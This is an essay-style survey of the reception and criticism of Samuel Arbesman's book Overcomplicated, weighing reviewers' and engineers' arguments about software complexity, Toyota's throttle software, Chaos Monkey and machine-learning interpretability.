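# Reception and criticism of Samuel Arbesman's claim that technology has become incomprehensible

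## What Arbesman claimed and how the book was received

Samuel Arbesman is a computational biologist by training and scientist in residence at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in science and technology startups. In his July 2016 book, *Overcomplicated: Technology at the Limits of Comprehension*, he argues that many technologies are now too complex for anyone, even experts, to understand fully. He includes everyday products as well as exotic ones. When a Reddit user asked for an example, Arbesman (2016), in *Science AMA Series*, named machine learning, desktop software, medical devices, kitchen appliances and the code in cars.

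The book received a modest number of reviews, most of them positive. Many more engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether technology has become incomprehensible without mentioning Arbesman.

Arbesman first raised the problem in relation to science, asking in *Explain It to Me Again, Computer* (2013) what would follow if technology made scientific discoveries that people could not understand. By early January 2014 he had extended the worry to infrastructure and law, in an essay for the online magazine Aeon. The source code of Windows had, by some estimates, grown tenfold in a decade, and no single person could understand all its parts at once. Arbesman also counted the US Code, the body of federal statutes, as a kind of technology. It had more than 22 million words and more than 80,000 internal links. The year 2000 bug did little damage, but he found it startling that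 nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

An information technology worker answered the essay almost at once in a blog post that borrowed its title, *Is our tech making the world too complex?* (2014). The blogger wrote that for decades no one person had been able to understand computer systems, and that the same had been true of market economies and farming ecologies for far longer. Some readers of the book later complained similarly that its diagnosis was not new.

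The book opens with 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its flights, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the Wall Street Journal's website went dark. People suspected an attack, but the causes were computer faults. In *The Rise of the Kluges*, Alexander (2016) explained to readers of the Wall Street Journal that Arbesman takes such days as early warnings about the fragility of the systems people rely on. United eventually traced its outage to a router, according to an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance that Low (2016) reposted as *Why People Feel Alone in An Age of Entanglement*. Finding the cause does little to weaken Arbesman's thesis. A bug matters to him because it exposes a gap between how people thought a system worked and how it does work, and engineers can close one such gap without knowing where the next one is. United had halted flights for a different fault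 a month earlier.

### Why systems outgrow their builders

Arbesman gives three causes of growing complexity. The first is accretion, in which engineers add new parts on top of old ones that they seldom remove. The second is interconnection, in which systems are linked so that a change in one can cause trouble in another. The third is edge cases, which are rare situations that a system must still handle, usually through an extra rule or exception.

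His calendar example, which Yuvaraj Kothandaraman retold in a December 2025 reader review on Goodreads' *Overcomplicated* page, shows how quickly a program's rules multiply. A program that keeps track of days needs a rule for leap years. Its users live in different places, so it also needs time zones. Many of those places move their clocks for daylight saving but Arizona does not, so the time-zone rules need exceptions. The program also has to handle holidays, some of which follow lunar calendars and move every year. To get historical dates right, it has to account for which calendar each region used at the time. Russians mark the October Revolution in November, for example, because Russia was still on the Julian calendar when it happened.

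Each of these additions is sensible, and each has to work with all the others. The exceptions are edge cases, and adding each one to the existing code is accretion. Interconnection would arise if the calendar had to exchange appointments with other programs that applied the rules slightly differently, though this extends Arbesman's example. In a real case, outside experts examined Toyota's software for a lawsuit after deaths in cars that had apparently accelerated out of control. According to Alexander, they concluded that at least some of the deaths came from unpredictable interaction between different pieces of software, with no particular part to blame.

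The result is a kluge, an inelegant, cobbled-together system that works but is hard to understand. Arbesman thinks such systems mostly can't be simplified, because much of their complexity is there for a reason. He told Reddit users that a self-driving car that can handle unusual weather and unusual pedestrians is safer than one that can't, but is often harder to understand.

All this matters more because nobody understands the whole design, and specialisation is one reason for that. Engineers divide a large system into components and rely on abstraction, which means giving each component a simple description so that others can use it without knowing its inner workings. This often works well, and Arbesman ranks abstraction among the most important ideas in engineering. But components are often less separate than their descriptions suggest. An engineer who knows one subsystem can then find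 that a fault depends on the inner workings of another, in a field they weren't trained in, and no one can master all the fields involved.

Old code makes the problem worse because knowledge of it disappears. On Reddit, Arbesman gave the example of the US tax authority, which still used systems from the 1960s, and said the people who truly understood such parts might have retired or died. Kothandaraman cites a case from the book. In the late 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration needed to fix the year 2000 bug in its air traffic control computers, which were IBM mainframes from the 1980s. It could find only two IBM employees who understood the microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, and both had retired.

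Arbesman calls the web of interconnected technologies, which nobody understands as a whole, "the Entanglement". He told RealClearBooks in *Technology is Too Complicated* that he adapted the term from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who had written of an "Age of Entanglement" in which each expert understands only a part. In that interview he again counted legal codes and public policy programmes among the systems that had become overcomplicated.

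### How strong the claim is

"Nobody understands it" can mean, from weakest to strongest, that a system's users do not understand it, that no living person fully understands it, or that no human being could.

Arbesman makes both of the stronger claims. He said on Julia Galef's podcast *Rationally Speaking* that no one, expert or otherwise, fully understands these technologies, according to a software tester's write-up in *It's Complicated* (2016). In the book he goes further, writing that most computer programs "will never be thoroughly comprehended by any human being", a line that LaFrance quotes.

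His evidence supports those two claims unequally. The story of the retired IBM employees shows that an organisation lost knowledge two people had once had, but it doesn't show that no human could have it. Specialisation mainly shows that nobody has learned every part. To conclude that nobody could, Arbesman needs a further premise about the brain. He supplied one on Reddit, where he said that the massive, nonlinear and interconnected systems people build are very different from what their brains handle well. (In a nonlinear system, a small change in one place can have a disproportionate effect in another.) This seems plausible for a car with millions of lines of code, but anecdotes about outages do not settle a claim about human capacity.

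Arbesman also denies that understanding is all or nothing. When a Reddit user asked how experts could improve a technology they did not understand, he replied that they understand it partially and improve it by changing something, running into an unexpected consequence, learning from it and repeating. In Brain Shaman's podcast episode *Sam Arbesman* (April 2026), he still treated understanding as a spectrum, with most real systems somewhere in the middle.

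The concession makes the thesis easier to defend and much less alarming, because a team that doesn't fully understand a system can still know enough to run it, repair it and predict most of what it will do. Much of the disagreement over the book is about how much people can do with such partial understanding, and whether they should be content with it.

### The remedy

Arbesman's advice rests on a contrast between two ways of thinking. Physics thinking explains a system by a few general principles that leave out detail, as a simple set of equations for gravity covers the orbits of the planets and the tides. Biological thinking means learning about a system by observing its details, exceptions and failures, and by small experiments. He told Galef, in the interview that *It's Complicated* quotes, that ignoring the details may mean missing most of what a system does. He thought people in a hurry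 to understand technology tended towards physics thinking because technologies are engineered.

A biological thinker treats a bug somewhat as a naturalist treats an odd specimen, as a clue to how the system works. Such a thinker can also use simulation to see the range of a system's behaviour without knowing all its details, and can choose the scale at which to study it. A biologist can study enzymes or organs. Similarly, Arbesman writes in a passage LaFrance quotes from the book, someone studying a computer can follow the signals in the circuits or look at the overall shape of a program.

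Along with the method, Arbesman recommends humility in place of fear or awe. He distrusts awe because it gives people an excuse to stop looking. He told LaFrance that saying everything is magical is too easy an "abdication of responsibility". Arbesman (2014) had earlier used the weather as a model for the attitude he wanted. People cannot control it or understand it in every detail, he wrote, but they predict it reasonably well, prepare for it, and muddle through when it surprises them.

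The publisher, Penguin Random House, made Arbesman's advice sound more radical than it is by telling prospective buyers that they must abandon their need for governing principles and "accept the chaos". Arbesman wants people to use biological thinking alongside physics thinking, and his praise of abstraction is hard to reconcile with giving up on principles.

### The reviews

Trade magazines covered the book before it came out, starting with Library Journal's *Arbesman, Samuel. Overcomplicated* (2016) on 15 June. Publishers Weekly's *Overcomplicated* (2016) praised the argument as thought-provoking and the prose as clear, though the reviewer expected the book to appeal mostly to readers interested in the theoretical side of computer science. Booklist's *Book Review* (2016) emphasised Arbesman's "compelling hopefulness for the future".

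Alexander's review in the Wall Street Journal, published the day the book came out, was the most thoughtful of the favourable ones. He thought Arbesman was "undoubtedly right" that full understanding of complex man-made systems is a dream. But he found the contrast between physicists and biologists exaggerated, and he did not want anyone to give up on a grand theory. Aaron Hughey of Western Kentucky University had fewer reservations. His review for a Kentucky newspaper, *Arbesman insightful, cautionary* (2016), praised the research and welcomed what he saw as an optimistic outlook.

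The philosopher Alva Noë also liked the book. In an essay for NPR, which KPBS carried as *Welcome To The Entanglement* (2016), he called its theme "curious and delightful" and found it plausible that people already live in the Entanglement. But he read Arbesman as prescribing a return to the intellectual modesty of an earlier time, with a deeper appreciation of where the new complexity comes from, and ended by asking whether that was enough.

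New Scientist ran a more mixed review by Regina Peldszus, which Experientia's *Overcomplicated (or when systems go feral)* reproduces at length. Peldszus saw the appeal of studying technology as a field biologist would, and compared it with ethnography, the close observation of people at work. But she objected that Arbesman leaves people out. She wrote that he treats even tax law and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as technological matters, and does not ask whether humans allow or even promote overcomplication.

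A columnist for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had expected the book to call for simpler systems and was prepared to argue against it (*Cozying Up to Complexity*, 2017). Instead, the columnist took its message to be that systems are unknowably complex and will become more so, and that everyone should get over it. Arbesman's account of the causes was familiar to engineers, who wanted to know what to do about them.

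Ordinary readers were lukewarm. By early 2026 the book averaged about 3.5 out of five on Goodreads, from 600 ratings. The most common score was three stars, with 221 ratings. Roughly half of the raters gave four or five stars, and about one in eight gave one or two. Because these raters are self-selected, the average is weak evidence of what engineers in general think, but the written reviews help explain it. One reader who works in technology agreed with most of the points but did not find them particularly insightful. Another, posting as Ari, judged the diagnosis correct but "not very novel or deep" and the biological remedy wrong. Kothandaraman admired the book far more, but still could not see how biological thinking would help an engineer who is building a system to prevent the next disaster.

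## Whether he overstates the problem and engineers can restore understanding

One argument that Arbesman overstates the problem comes from Alexander, a reviewer who agreed that nobody can fully understand complex man-made systems. Alexander added that scientists had given up on full understanding centuries ago. In the early 17th century, René Descartes insisted that rigorous reasoning could explain the whole world, but his approach led nowhere. Half a century later, Isaac Newton explained both falling stones and the motion of the planets with a single law of gravity, while admitting that he did not know where gravity came from. Descartes's followers accused him of bringing magical powers back into science. Alexander thinks Newton's admission made his mathematics possible.

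If that is right, complete understanding was never the standard, and engineers have lost less than the book implies. But Newton knew what he didn't understand. The gap was in one place, and his law made good predictions despite it. An engineer working on a large program often doesn't know where the gaps are until a bug exposes one. Alexander's history shows that people can do excellent work with incomplete understanding, but it doesn't show that engineers understand any particular system well enough.

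Practitioners mostly found the diagnosis true but familiar. The IT worker who answered Arbesman's Aeon essay in 2014 thought that anyone who had written simple programs at school would recognise the problem. Students debug a program until it appears to work, then feel uneasy because they don't know exactly how it works. The blogger thought modern systems differed from older ones only in degree. The IEEE Spectrum columnist also found Arbesman's account of the causes familiar, and noted that Arbesman passes quickly over the ways engineers usually manage complexity, such as abstraction and clean coding habits.

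If anything, these complaints support Arbesman's claim that technology has become incomprehensible, because they come from people in a position to know. They also suggest that engineers have long coped with systems that none of them fully understood.

### Knowing what matters without knowing everything

Engineers can manage this partly because a person can be certain of one fact about a program while knowing very little else about what it does. Suppose a program passes through 300 two-way branches in a row, and each can go either way regardless of the others. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible routes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion routes every second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to finish, so Arbesman is right that nobody will ever trace them all.

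Suppose the program has a counter that starts at zero, and each branch adds either 0 or 1 to it. Before the first branch, the counter is 0. If it is at most *k* after *k* branches, then it is at most *k* + 1 after the next one, because no branch adds more than 1. By induction, the counter can never exceed 300. This proof covers every route, so no one has to check them individually. It is a small example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property.

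The proof covers only the property the programmer chose to prove, which may not be the one they needed. Suppose the programmer stored the counter in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. In many programming languages, adding 1 to 255 would then reset the counter to zero. The counter would still never exceed 300, as proved, but the count could be badly wrong.

The proof also assumes that nothing except the branches changes the counter. If another part of the program can write to it, or a hardware fault alters it, the induction fails. Even a correct count is no use if a broken sensor sends the program false information. Large systems have many such connections, so Arbesman's worry about interconnection still applies despite the example. But an engineer can often design the program so that other code cannot write to the counter, so how much people can know about a system depends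 partly on how they build it.

### The case for discipline

Some computer scientists have put much more weight on that last point, though they were not responding to Arbesman. A decade before Arbesman's Aeon essay, Leslie Lamport, then at Microsoft, complained in *The Future of Computing* (2003) that people had started to think of programs as biological systems. He thought this meant giving up on understanding the systems people build, and that nobody could make software dependable without understanding it. He wanted programmers to return to an idea that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s, that a program is a mathematical object that people can reason about logically.

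Lamport called it naive to hope, as some early researchers had, that programmers would prove everything. In 2003, he said, full proof was economical only in a few applications, mainly fairly small programs on which lives depended. He wanted programmers to ask what a program was supposed to do and whether they could prove that it did it, and to keep systems simple enough to understand. He reported that engineers at Intel improved their design process after they had to describe their designs mathematically.

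On this view, engineers cause much of the incomprehensibility themselves. Lamport's example was Microsoft's Outlook mail program. He could open a file in an ordinary folder by dragging it onto a program's icon, but he could not do the same with a file attached to a message. He could find no explanation and blamed programmers who did not think logically. This is weak evidence, because he was guessing at how the software worked. He guessed that the feature depended on Outlook and Windows passing information to each other, so Arbesman could equally use the example to illustrate interconnection. Lamport also conceded that programs that do a lot for people are inherently complex. He objected to needless complexity, but did not estimate how much of the complexity was needless.

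In the early days of software engineering, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned programmers not to lose "intellectual control" of their programs because of size and complexity. Fairbanks (2019), a software engineer at Google, returns to this warning in *Intellectual Control*. He thinks that some of today's software is under such control and some is not. He borrows the programmer Rich Hickey's comparison of writing software to driving, with tests as the guardrails. A driver who keeps hitting the guardrails may still arrive, but does not have the car under control.

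An engineer with intellectual control has built a theory of how the program works, and can usually change it without breaking the tests. Fairbanks contrasts this with an engineer who inherits a program after the people who wrote it have left, never forms such a theory, and tries one change after another until the tests pass. He calls this statistical control, because tests sample only some of the program's possible behaviour. He thinks most engineers use a mixture, understanding some parts of a program and relying on the tests for the rest.

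His distinction exposes a weakness in Arbesman's idea of partial understanding, in which experts learn from a system's surprises. Sometimes those lessons add up to a theory, and the engineer has restored understanding. An engineer whose lessons never add up to one is protected only against the failures that someone thought to test for. Both engineers understand the system partially, but the first is much better prepared when something new goes wrong.

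*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) makes the most sweeping argument. Joshua Kroll, then at the University of California, Berkeley, does not mention Arbesman, but he rejects the idea that complexity makes some systems impossible to understand. When a system is inscrutable, he blames the choices of the people who design and run it. They decided that it was fit for some purpose, so they should be able to explain what it is for, why they built it that way and how they know it works. Outsiders can also learn a good deal by measuring its inputs and outputs.

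Kroll's model is safety-critical engineering, in which designers start from properties that must always hold. They might require, for example, that a pilot's control always moves the right surface on the aircraft. To guarantee this, they might fit several actuators to move the surface, so that the others still work if one fails. In its publicity for the book, Penguin Random House uses aircraft to suggest nearly the opposite, asking why the programming inside planes "occasionally" surprises its creators. Both could be right, because software can surprise the people who wrote it and still stay within limits they have guaranteed.

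Kroll reaches his conclusion partly by changing what counts as understanding. He thinks people often do not need to know a system's precise mechanisms, and he accepts that there are mathematical limits to what anyone can learn by analysing software. Arbesman's claim is about mechanisms and details, so it can be true even if most of what Kroll says is right. But Kroll does undermine the use of complexity as an excuse. He calls it malpractice to deploy inadequate technology and then describe the results as inscrutable. This seems fair when a company builds a new system, but harsh when an engineer inherits a forty-year-old one that the organisation can't switch off.

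Arbesman agrees that abstraction is essential but replies that it breaks down when components are not truly distinct. He therefore thinks modular design, which divides a system into largely separate parts, only delays the problem. He does not think starting over solves it either, because replacements that work tend to become as complex as what they replaced.

These replies work well against anyone who hopes to understand everything, but less well against Lamport and Kroll, who mainly want engineers to be sure of the most important properties. A delay of twenty years may also be well worthwhile. A replacement can be as complex as the old system but much safer if its designers have isolated the parts that could kill someone.

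### Toyota's unintended acceleration

By 2011, investigators had found several explanations for why some Toyota cars accelerated against their drivers' will. Yet Penguin Random House lists this acceleration among the mysteries whose answers "still elude us" after analysis by top experts.

In March 2010, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to help it examine Toyota's electronic throttle control, which connects the accelerator pedal to the engine with electronic signals instead of a mechanical link. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) identified two mechanical defects: floor mats could trap the accelerator, and some pedals could stick. Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles because of them.

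Most complaints, however, involved cars that had been stationary or moving very slowly, and their drivers often said that the brakes had not worked. NHTSA thought that these drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 2010 it inspected data recorders from crashed cars, and they supported this explanation except in one case, where the pedal had been trapped. NHTSA attributed the rarer and more dangerous high-speed incidents mainly to floor mats. NASA found no electronic cause of large throttle openings. It found that two faults could in theory combine to cause unintended acceleration, but it had no evidence that this had ever happened.

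Philip Koopman argues in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that this did not clear the software. Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was not neutral, since he had testified against Toyota as an expert witness, but his criticisms of the investigation are specific. He says that NASA had limited time and information, and that its reports did not analyse the software on a second chip that was supposed to monitor the main processor. He adds that NASA wrongly believed the 2005 cars had a form of memory protection, apparently because Toyota had told it so.

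Koopman testified in the Bookout trial, held in Oklahoma in October 2013 over a fatal crash in 2007. Neither the floor-mat recall nor the sticky-pedal recall covered the car, a 2005 Camry. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle system, and their other software expert, Michael Barr, offered a theory of what had gone wrong.

Barr's theory centred on software known in court as Task X. Many times a second, Task X checked the accelerator pedal and set how far the throttle should open. An engineer who reviewed the trial materials for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) explains how Task X could have failed. The operating system used a single bit of memory to record whether each task was active. If a bug or a hardware fault changed that bit, Task X would stop running and nothing would correct the error. The throttle could then stay open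 even after the driver lifted their foot.

The second chip ran a safety check that could catch this, but only after the driver pressed or released the brake. Koopman adds that a driver who was already braking when Task X stopped running might have to release the brake completely before the check worked. Few people would think to do that in a runaway car.

Alexander's review gave the impression that the experts could blame only an unpredictable interaction between pieces of software. But Barr testified that the death of Task X, possibly in combination with other tasks, had more likely than not caused the loss of control.

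The jury agreed that the throttle system was to blame and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages, and continued to deny that the system was flawed. The verdict is weak evidence about the cause, since the jurors were not engineers and needed only to find the plaintiffs' account more likely than not. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a November 2013 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor read the evidence as showing plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration, but nothing that directly linked them to this crash. The engineer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine went further and called Barr's theory "not credible", but had not seen Toyota's source code and disclosed that several carmakers had since hired the engineer's company.

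The evidence of poor engineering is much stronger than the evidence about the crash, and some of the most damaging figures Koopman cites come from NASA. The accelerator pedal sent two signals so that one could check the other, but both passed through the same part of one chip, where a single fault could corrupt them together. NASA found that 82% of the data objects in the Camry software were accessible to every task. In the counter example, this would be like letting almost any part of the program change the count.

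The function that calculated the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long and scored 146 on a standard complexity measure, where engineers consider anything above 50 untestable. Toyota had no plan for testing it separately. The software had a watchdog, a timer meant to restart the processor if the program stopped working properly, but it did not detect when Task X stopped running. According to trial testimony, Toyota had no bug tracking system and no formal specifications for this software. Voluntary industry guidelines from 1994 set out better practices, but Toyota did not claim to have followed them.

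In July 2016, a Reddit user asked Arbesman for an example of a technology too complex to understand, and he linked to Koopman's case study. He said that cars with millions of lines of code crash, and that people can point to the complexity but are "unsure of the details". The case study is an odd choice to support this because it consists largely of such details. The main throttle program had about 257,000 lines of code, and Koopman traces the danger to specific design decisions that accepted safety practice would have ruled out.

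Some of the record does support Arbesman. NASA's specialists found it too difficult to calculate the longest time the tasks in Toyota's software could take to run. Koopman himself argues that no carmaker can test every combination of faults and driving conditions. Toyota tested its cars over about 35 million miles and its software modules for 11 million hours, but he estimates this came to only an hour or two for each vehicle produced.

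Koopman concludes from this that engineers need to design systems that stay safe when something unexpected happens. He estimates that random hardware faults alone would cause a dangerous error about once every 12 days, per chip, across a single model year of Camrys. Nobody can predict which car will be affected, but engineers can contain the fault in one part of the system and have an independent part detect it, without knowing everything the software might do.

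The Toyota record shows neglected safety practice much more clearly than unknowable complexity. The neglect may also account for some of the mystery. Task X set most of the car's diagnostic trouble codes, so its failure could also have prevented the car from recording what had gone wrong. Arbesman could still reply that good methods are little help if large companies fail to use them, and that old decisions make this more likely. Toyota, for example, said it did not use the industry's 1998 coding rules in its 2002 cars because its own rules were older.

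## Whether his advice to accept partial understanding is complacent

Arbesman's remedy is more active than the word "accept" suggests. He expects large systems to surprise the people who run them, and he wants those people to learn from each bug, make small changes at the edges of a system and watch what follows, and sometimes cause failures on purpose. In a passage from the book that Farnam Street reprints, his model is the field biologist, who studies how a handful of species interact instead of trying to take in a whole ecosystem at once, and remembers how much that leaves out.

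An engineer who reviewed Arbesman's ideas in a column for EE World gives an example from genetics. Researchers tried to breed a darker purple petunia and got a white one. In working out why, they discovered a new way of manipulating genes, which biologists now use routinely.

Netflix runs its video service on a very large number of rented servers, any of which can fail without warning. Its Chaos Monkey program deliberately causes failures by shutting down a randomly chosen server while customers are using the service. The program does this during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with any trouble.

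Suppose ten identical servers produce the list of recommended films, and their designers believe that any nine could carry the load. Chaos Monkey shuts one down. If viewers notice nothing, the designers have some evidence that they were right. If the list stops loading, they were wrong, perhaps because one server held data that the others lacked, or because another program kept waiting for the dead server instead of trying a live one. The engineers can fix the fault without understanding the rest of Netflix. They also know that Chaos Monkey will eventually shut down one of their own servers, so they have a reason to design for the loss from the start.

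The method finds only the kinds of failure that someone chose to cause. A service with 1,000 servers can lose one in 1,000 ways, but two in 499,500 ways and three in about 166 million. A slide from Arbesman's talk *Risk, Resilience, and Technological Complexity* has the heading "Robust Yet Fragile", a phrase complexity scientists use for systems that withstand the shocks their designers prepared for and collapse under others. A service that has survived years of Chaos Monkey could still be fragile in this sense.

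### The charge of resignation

The IEEE Spectrum columnist took the book's advice to be "just get over it", which doesn't sound much like any of this. A Daily Kos blogger noted in February 2017 that the columnist was Robert W. Lucky. Lucky had led communications research at Bell Labs, according to BYU Speeches' profile *Robert W. Lucky*, and had written the column since January 1982, by his own account in *On reflections* (2014). A Goodreads reader summed up the book in almost the same way, as saying that the world is complicated and nobody can understand it, "but that's ok".

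Lucky's main complaint was the lack of practical advice. The EE World columnist was more worried. The columnist had been trained to simplify a problem until mathematics could predict the result, as engineers do for a steel bridge, and took Arbesman to mean that people should not even try to understand complex systems that way.

That goes further than Arbesman does, since his advice to learn from a system's surprises would make no sense if he had given up on understanding. He also wrote on Reddit that complexity is acceptable as long as people build it in intentionally and are aware of the unexpected consequences.

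This condition is stricter than he seems to notice. He describes accretion as a process in which engineers choose each addition but nobody chooses the total, so much of the technology in the book would not meet the condition, and he could have been much harder on it. The charge of resignation is unfair to his method, but he says much more about how people should adjust to complicated systems than about when they should refuse to build them.

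### Whether biological thinking is a method

Alexander doubted that biologists and physicists differ in the way Arbesman's argument requires. His counterexample was Carolus Linnaeus, the 18th-century Swedish naturalist, who patiently collected and observed but also tried to fit every living thing into a single system of classification. Alexander concluded that successful science requires both gathering facts and building systems, and that biologists and physicists do both.

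Arbesman grants much of this. In an Ars Technica article that Low (2016) reposted, he calls Charles Darwin a unifying force in biology and says that both traditions want general, predictive theories. But he thinks biologists are usually more comfortable with facts that no sweeping theory explains, and more willing to settle for a modest model. One Goodreads reader pointed out that dividing all thinking into two kinds is itself an overarching generalisation that strips away the details.

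With these concessions, biological thinking becomes advice about emphasis, which is to collect odd cases before trusting a theory and to keep them even if they contradict it. The petunias support this advice, but they also support Alexander. The white flowers were valuable because biologists went on to find a general mechanism by which cells silence genes.

Dave Bacon, who builds software systems for work, wanted something more specific. In *Book: Overcomplicated*, Bacon mostly agreed with Arbesman, including about the need for new approaches, but thought Arbesman's book left out the techniques that practitioners use to protect themselves from complexity. Bacon expected many of the best ideas to come from distributed computing, the design of programs that run across many machines.

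One such technique shows what Bacon may have had in mind. Suppose a shop's computer sends a payment request to a bank's computer and gets no answer. The shop can't tell whether the request was lost or the payment went through and only the reply was lost. If it sends the request again, it may charge the customer twice. Engineers avoid this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank take each numbered payment only once. The shop can then repeat the request until it gets an answer, without ever learning what went wrong. This example would have helped Arbesman's case, because the technique lets people act safely on partial understanding. Chaos Monkey also comes from distributed computing, but it only tests precautions that engineers have to think of themselves.

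The most technical criticism, and a good one, comes from Ari, the Goodreads reader who thought the biological remedy was wrong. Ari says that closely observing particular parts and pairs of parts does not scale to larger systems, and does not help an engineer predict what will happen when a quantity changes, such as the volume of data or the number of machines. Ari also sees a contradiction in recommending simulation, since a useful simulator needs sound abstractions of whatever it simulates, and those come from physics thinking.

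A simple queue, which is not Ari's example, illustrates the point about prediction. Suppose a server can answer an average of 100 requests a second, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second. In the simplest standard model, the average time between a request's arrival and its answer is 1/(100 − λ) seconds.

| Requests per second (λ) | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 seconds |
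| 50 | 0.020 seconds |
| 90 | 0.100 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second |

The server's queue grows without limit once traffic reaches 100 requests a second. An engineer could predict this from the formula, but not from watching traffic grow from 10 requests a second to 50. The delay would rise by less than a hundredth of a second over that range, so someone relying on those observations would naturally conclude that the server could take another fivefold increase.

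But the formula assumes that people wait patiently. Real users reload a slow page, and each reload sends another request, so the server can collapse well before the model predicts. Engineers often learn about this behaviour from an outage. Ari is right that observation can't replace general models, and Arbesman can agree, since he wants both.

Arbesman also has a partial answer on simulation, which he recommends for systems that people only partly understand. A programmer can write a simulation without a theory of the whole system, but needs rules for its parts, such as how fast a server works and when a user gives up. Ari's objection still applies to those rules. If the programmer forgets that users reload slow pages, the simulated server will handle traffic that would overload the real one.

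### Whether humility makes anyone safer

Arbesman also has advice for people who only use technology. He told RealClearBooks that they could protect themselves from unhealthy attitudes by "peeking underneath the hood". When someone on Reddit asked how to help an 88-year-old grandparent learn to use a computer and a tablet, Arbesman recommended starting with one or two programs and making clear that it is fine to mess around, get lost and do something wrong.

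Arbesman's advice to learn a little about how a system works is good for a tablet. Galef, interviewing him on her podcast, asked how such partial understanding would reduce any serious risk. Arbesman granted the point, but said that it gives people better expectations, so they are less surprised when a system fails.

Better expectations can make people safer in some cases. In May 2016, a Tesla that was driving itself failed to distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A driver who expects a car's sensors to fail in unusual light has more reason to keep watching the road. But this protects people only if they can intervene. An airline passenger or a patient under a radiation machine can expect a failure and still be unable to do anything about it.

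The EE World columnist made a similar distinction, suggesting that poking at a system to see what happens may be adequate when lives do not depend on it. The columnist had been trying to help a 79-year-old friend whose new printer stopped working after her internet provider replaced her router, and she could manage without printing for a while. The columnist was much less comfortable with driverless vehicles that even their designers couldn't explain in detail.

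The difficulty with learning from bugs is that someone has to suffer them first. Arbesman's book includes the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. According to Kothandaraman's Goodreads review, the safety analysis had not considered software a possible cause of failure because the engineers assumed that software does not wear out.

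The same case also provides the best argument for humility. Engineers who expected their software to surprise them would have had a strong reason to fit a separate device that cut off the beam whatever the software did. Such humility leads to the designs that Kroll and Koopman recommend. Causing faults deliberately can also help, if engineers do it before anyone is at risk. For example, a carmaker can stop each software task in turn on a test bench and check that the throttle closes. This would test for the kind of failure that Barr blamed for the Toyota crash.

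Noë (2016) asked whether intellectual modesty was enough, and took the book's lesson to be that people are not as smart as they think. Arbesman denies that humility is a cop-out. He argues that it commits people to continual repair, because they know their understanding is incomplete, and to talking openly about risk. His slides include the headings "Iterative Understanding" and "Risk Communication". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks humility means doing nothing. It answers Galef only in part, since a company can repair its product continually and still discover the worst fault only after someone has died.

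### Who is responsible for the complexity

Repair and openness also need someone to carry them out, and Arbesman says little about who that should be. In the review that Experientia reproduces, Peldszus objected that the book leaves people out, calling this an "uncanny omission". Peldszus suggested that people may add to the complexity by accident, by allowing it or by promoting it. Ethnographers could help find out which, since they have already studied weapons laboratories, utility regulators and the control rooms of Mars missions.

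Tax law, one of Peldszus's two examples, shows why this matters. Arbesman treats legal codes much like engineered systems, and he told RealClearBooks, quoting the lawyer Philip K. Howard, that modern law is "too dense to be knowable". But a calendar program needs a leap-year rule because of how the Earth moves, while a tax code has an exemption because someone asked for it and a legislature agreed. American companies that sell tax software also profit from this complexity and have lobbied against simpler ways of filing.

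Peldszus's other example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, illustrates the point more clearly. Alexander mentions it as a disaster from a simpler time, when experts could still trace a failure to one part, in this case rubber O-ring seals that had lost their flexibility in the cold. The seals explain how the shuttle broke up, but not why it was launched that morning. Engineers at the company that made the rocket boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them.

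Arbesman could reply that complexity can build up without anyone being at fault. Each addition to a system may be sensible, and the people who made the early ones may be long gone. Looking for someone to blame can also make engineers hide their mistakes, which would prevent the open discussion of risk that he wants. This is a fair answer to critics who assume bad faith, but Peldszus explicitly allows for accidents and neglect. Even where nobody intended the complexity, people still chose not to pay for removing the old parts and decided that the system was fit to use.

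Simplicity is also not a neutral goal, because someone has to choose which complexity to keep, and some people gain from that choice while others lose. The Daily Kos blogger, who had not read Arbesman's book but applied Lucky's summary of it to politics, observed that if simplicity is the only guide, "deregulation wins every time". Rules that limit methane leaks make the law more complicated, but people who benefit from the rules may think that worthwhile.

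Georgina Voss's later book, *Systems Ultra* (2024), is the kind of study that Peldszus found missing, though it covers complex systems in general and is not a reply to Arbesman. Voss asks which features of human-made systems people designed and which emerged unintentionally. In a comment that the Portobello Bookshop quotes, Bryan Gardiner of MIT Technology Review praised her for examining the power structures behind large systems and for dispelling stories about their "inscrutability and inevitability".

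Those stories can serve as the excuse that Kroll objected to, because a company that says nobody could have understood its product also implies that nobody is to blame. Arbesman does not draw that conclusion, and he criticises awe because it lets people abdicate responsibility. But he treats this mainly as a fault in people's attitude to technology, when it can also suit a manufacturer or a government. He could accept Peldszus's objection without giving up his thesis, because a company that cannot predict every way its product will fail still decides how thoroughly to test it and whether to warn users.

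## How deep learning changed the dispute

On Reddit in July 2016, Arbesman gave machine learning as his first example of technology too complex to understand. In machine learning, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a program until its output fits a set of examples, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. Arbesman said people understand this procedure in general terms and can see the trained system's output. But he said they might never know in detail how the system produced it, because it has too many interacting parts for anyone to keep in mind at once.

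He also saw that such systems differ from old software. He wrote that techniques like neural networks can find solutions no human would have thought of, and that the results have "little reason at all to accord with how we can think about technology". This did not seem to trouble him much. He expected scientists to work in partnership with machines and accept a reduced understanding, though he granted that understanding a solution helps a good deal in debugging it.

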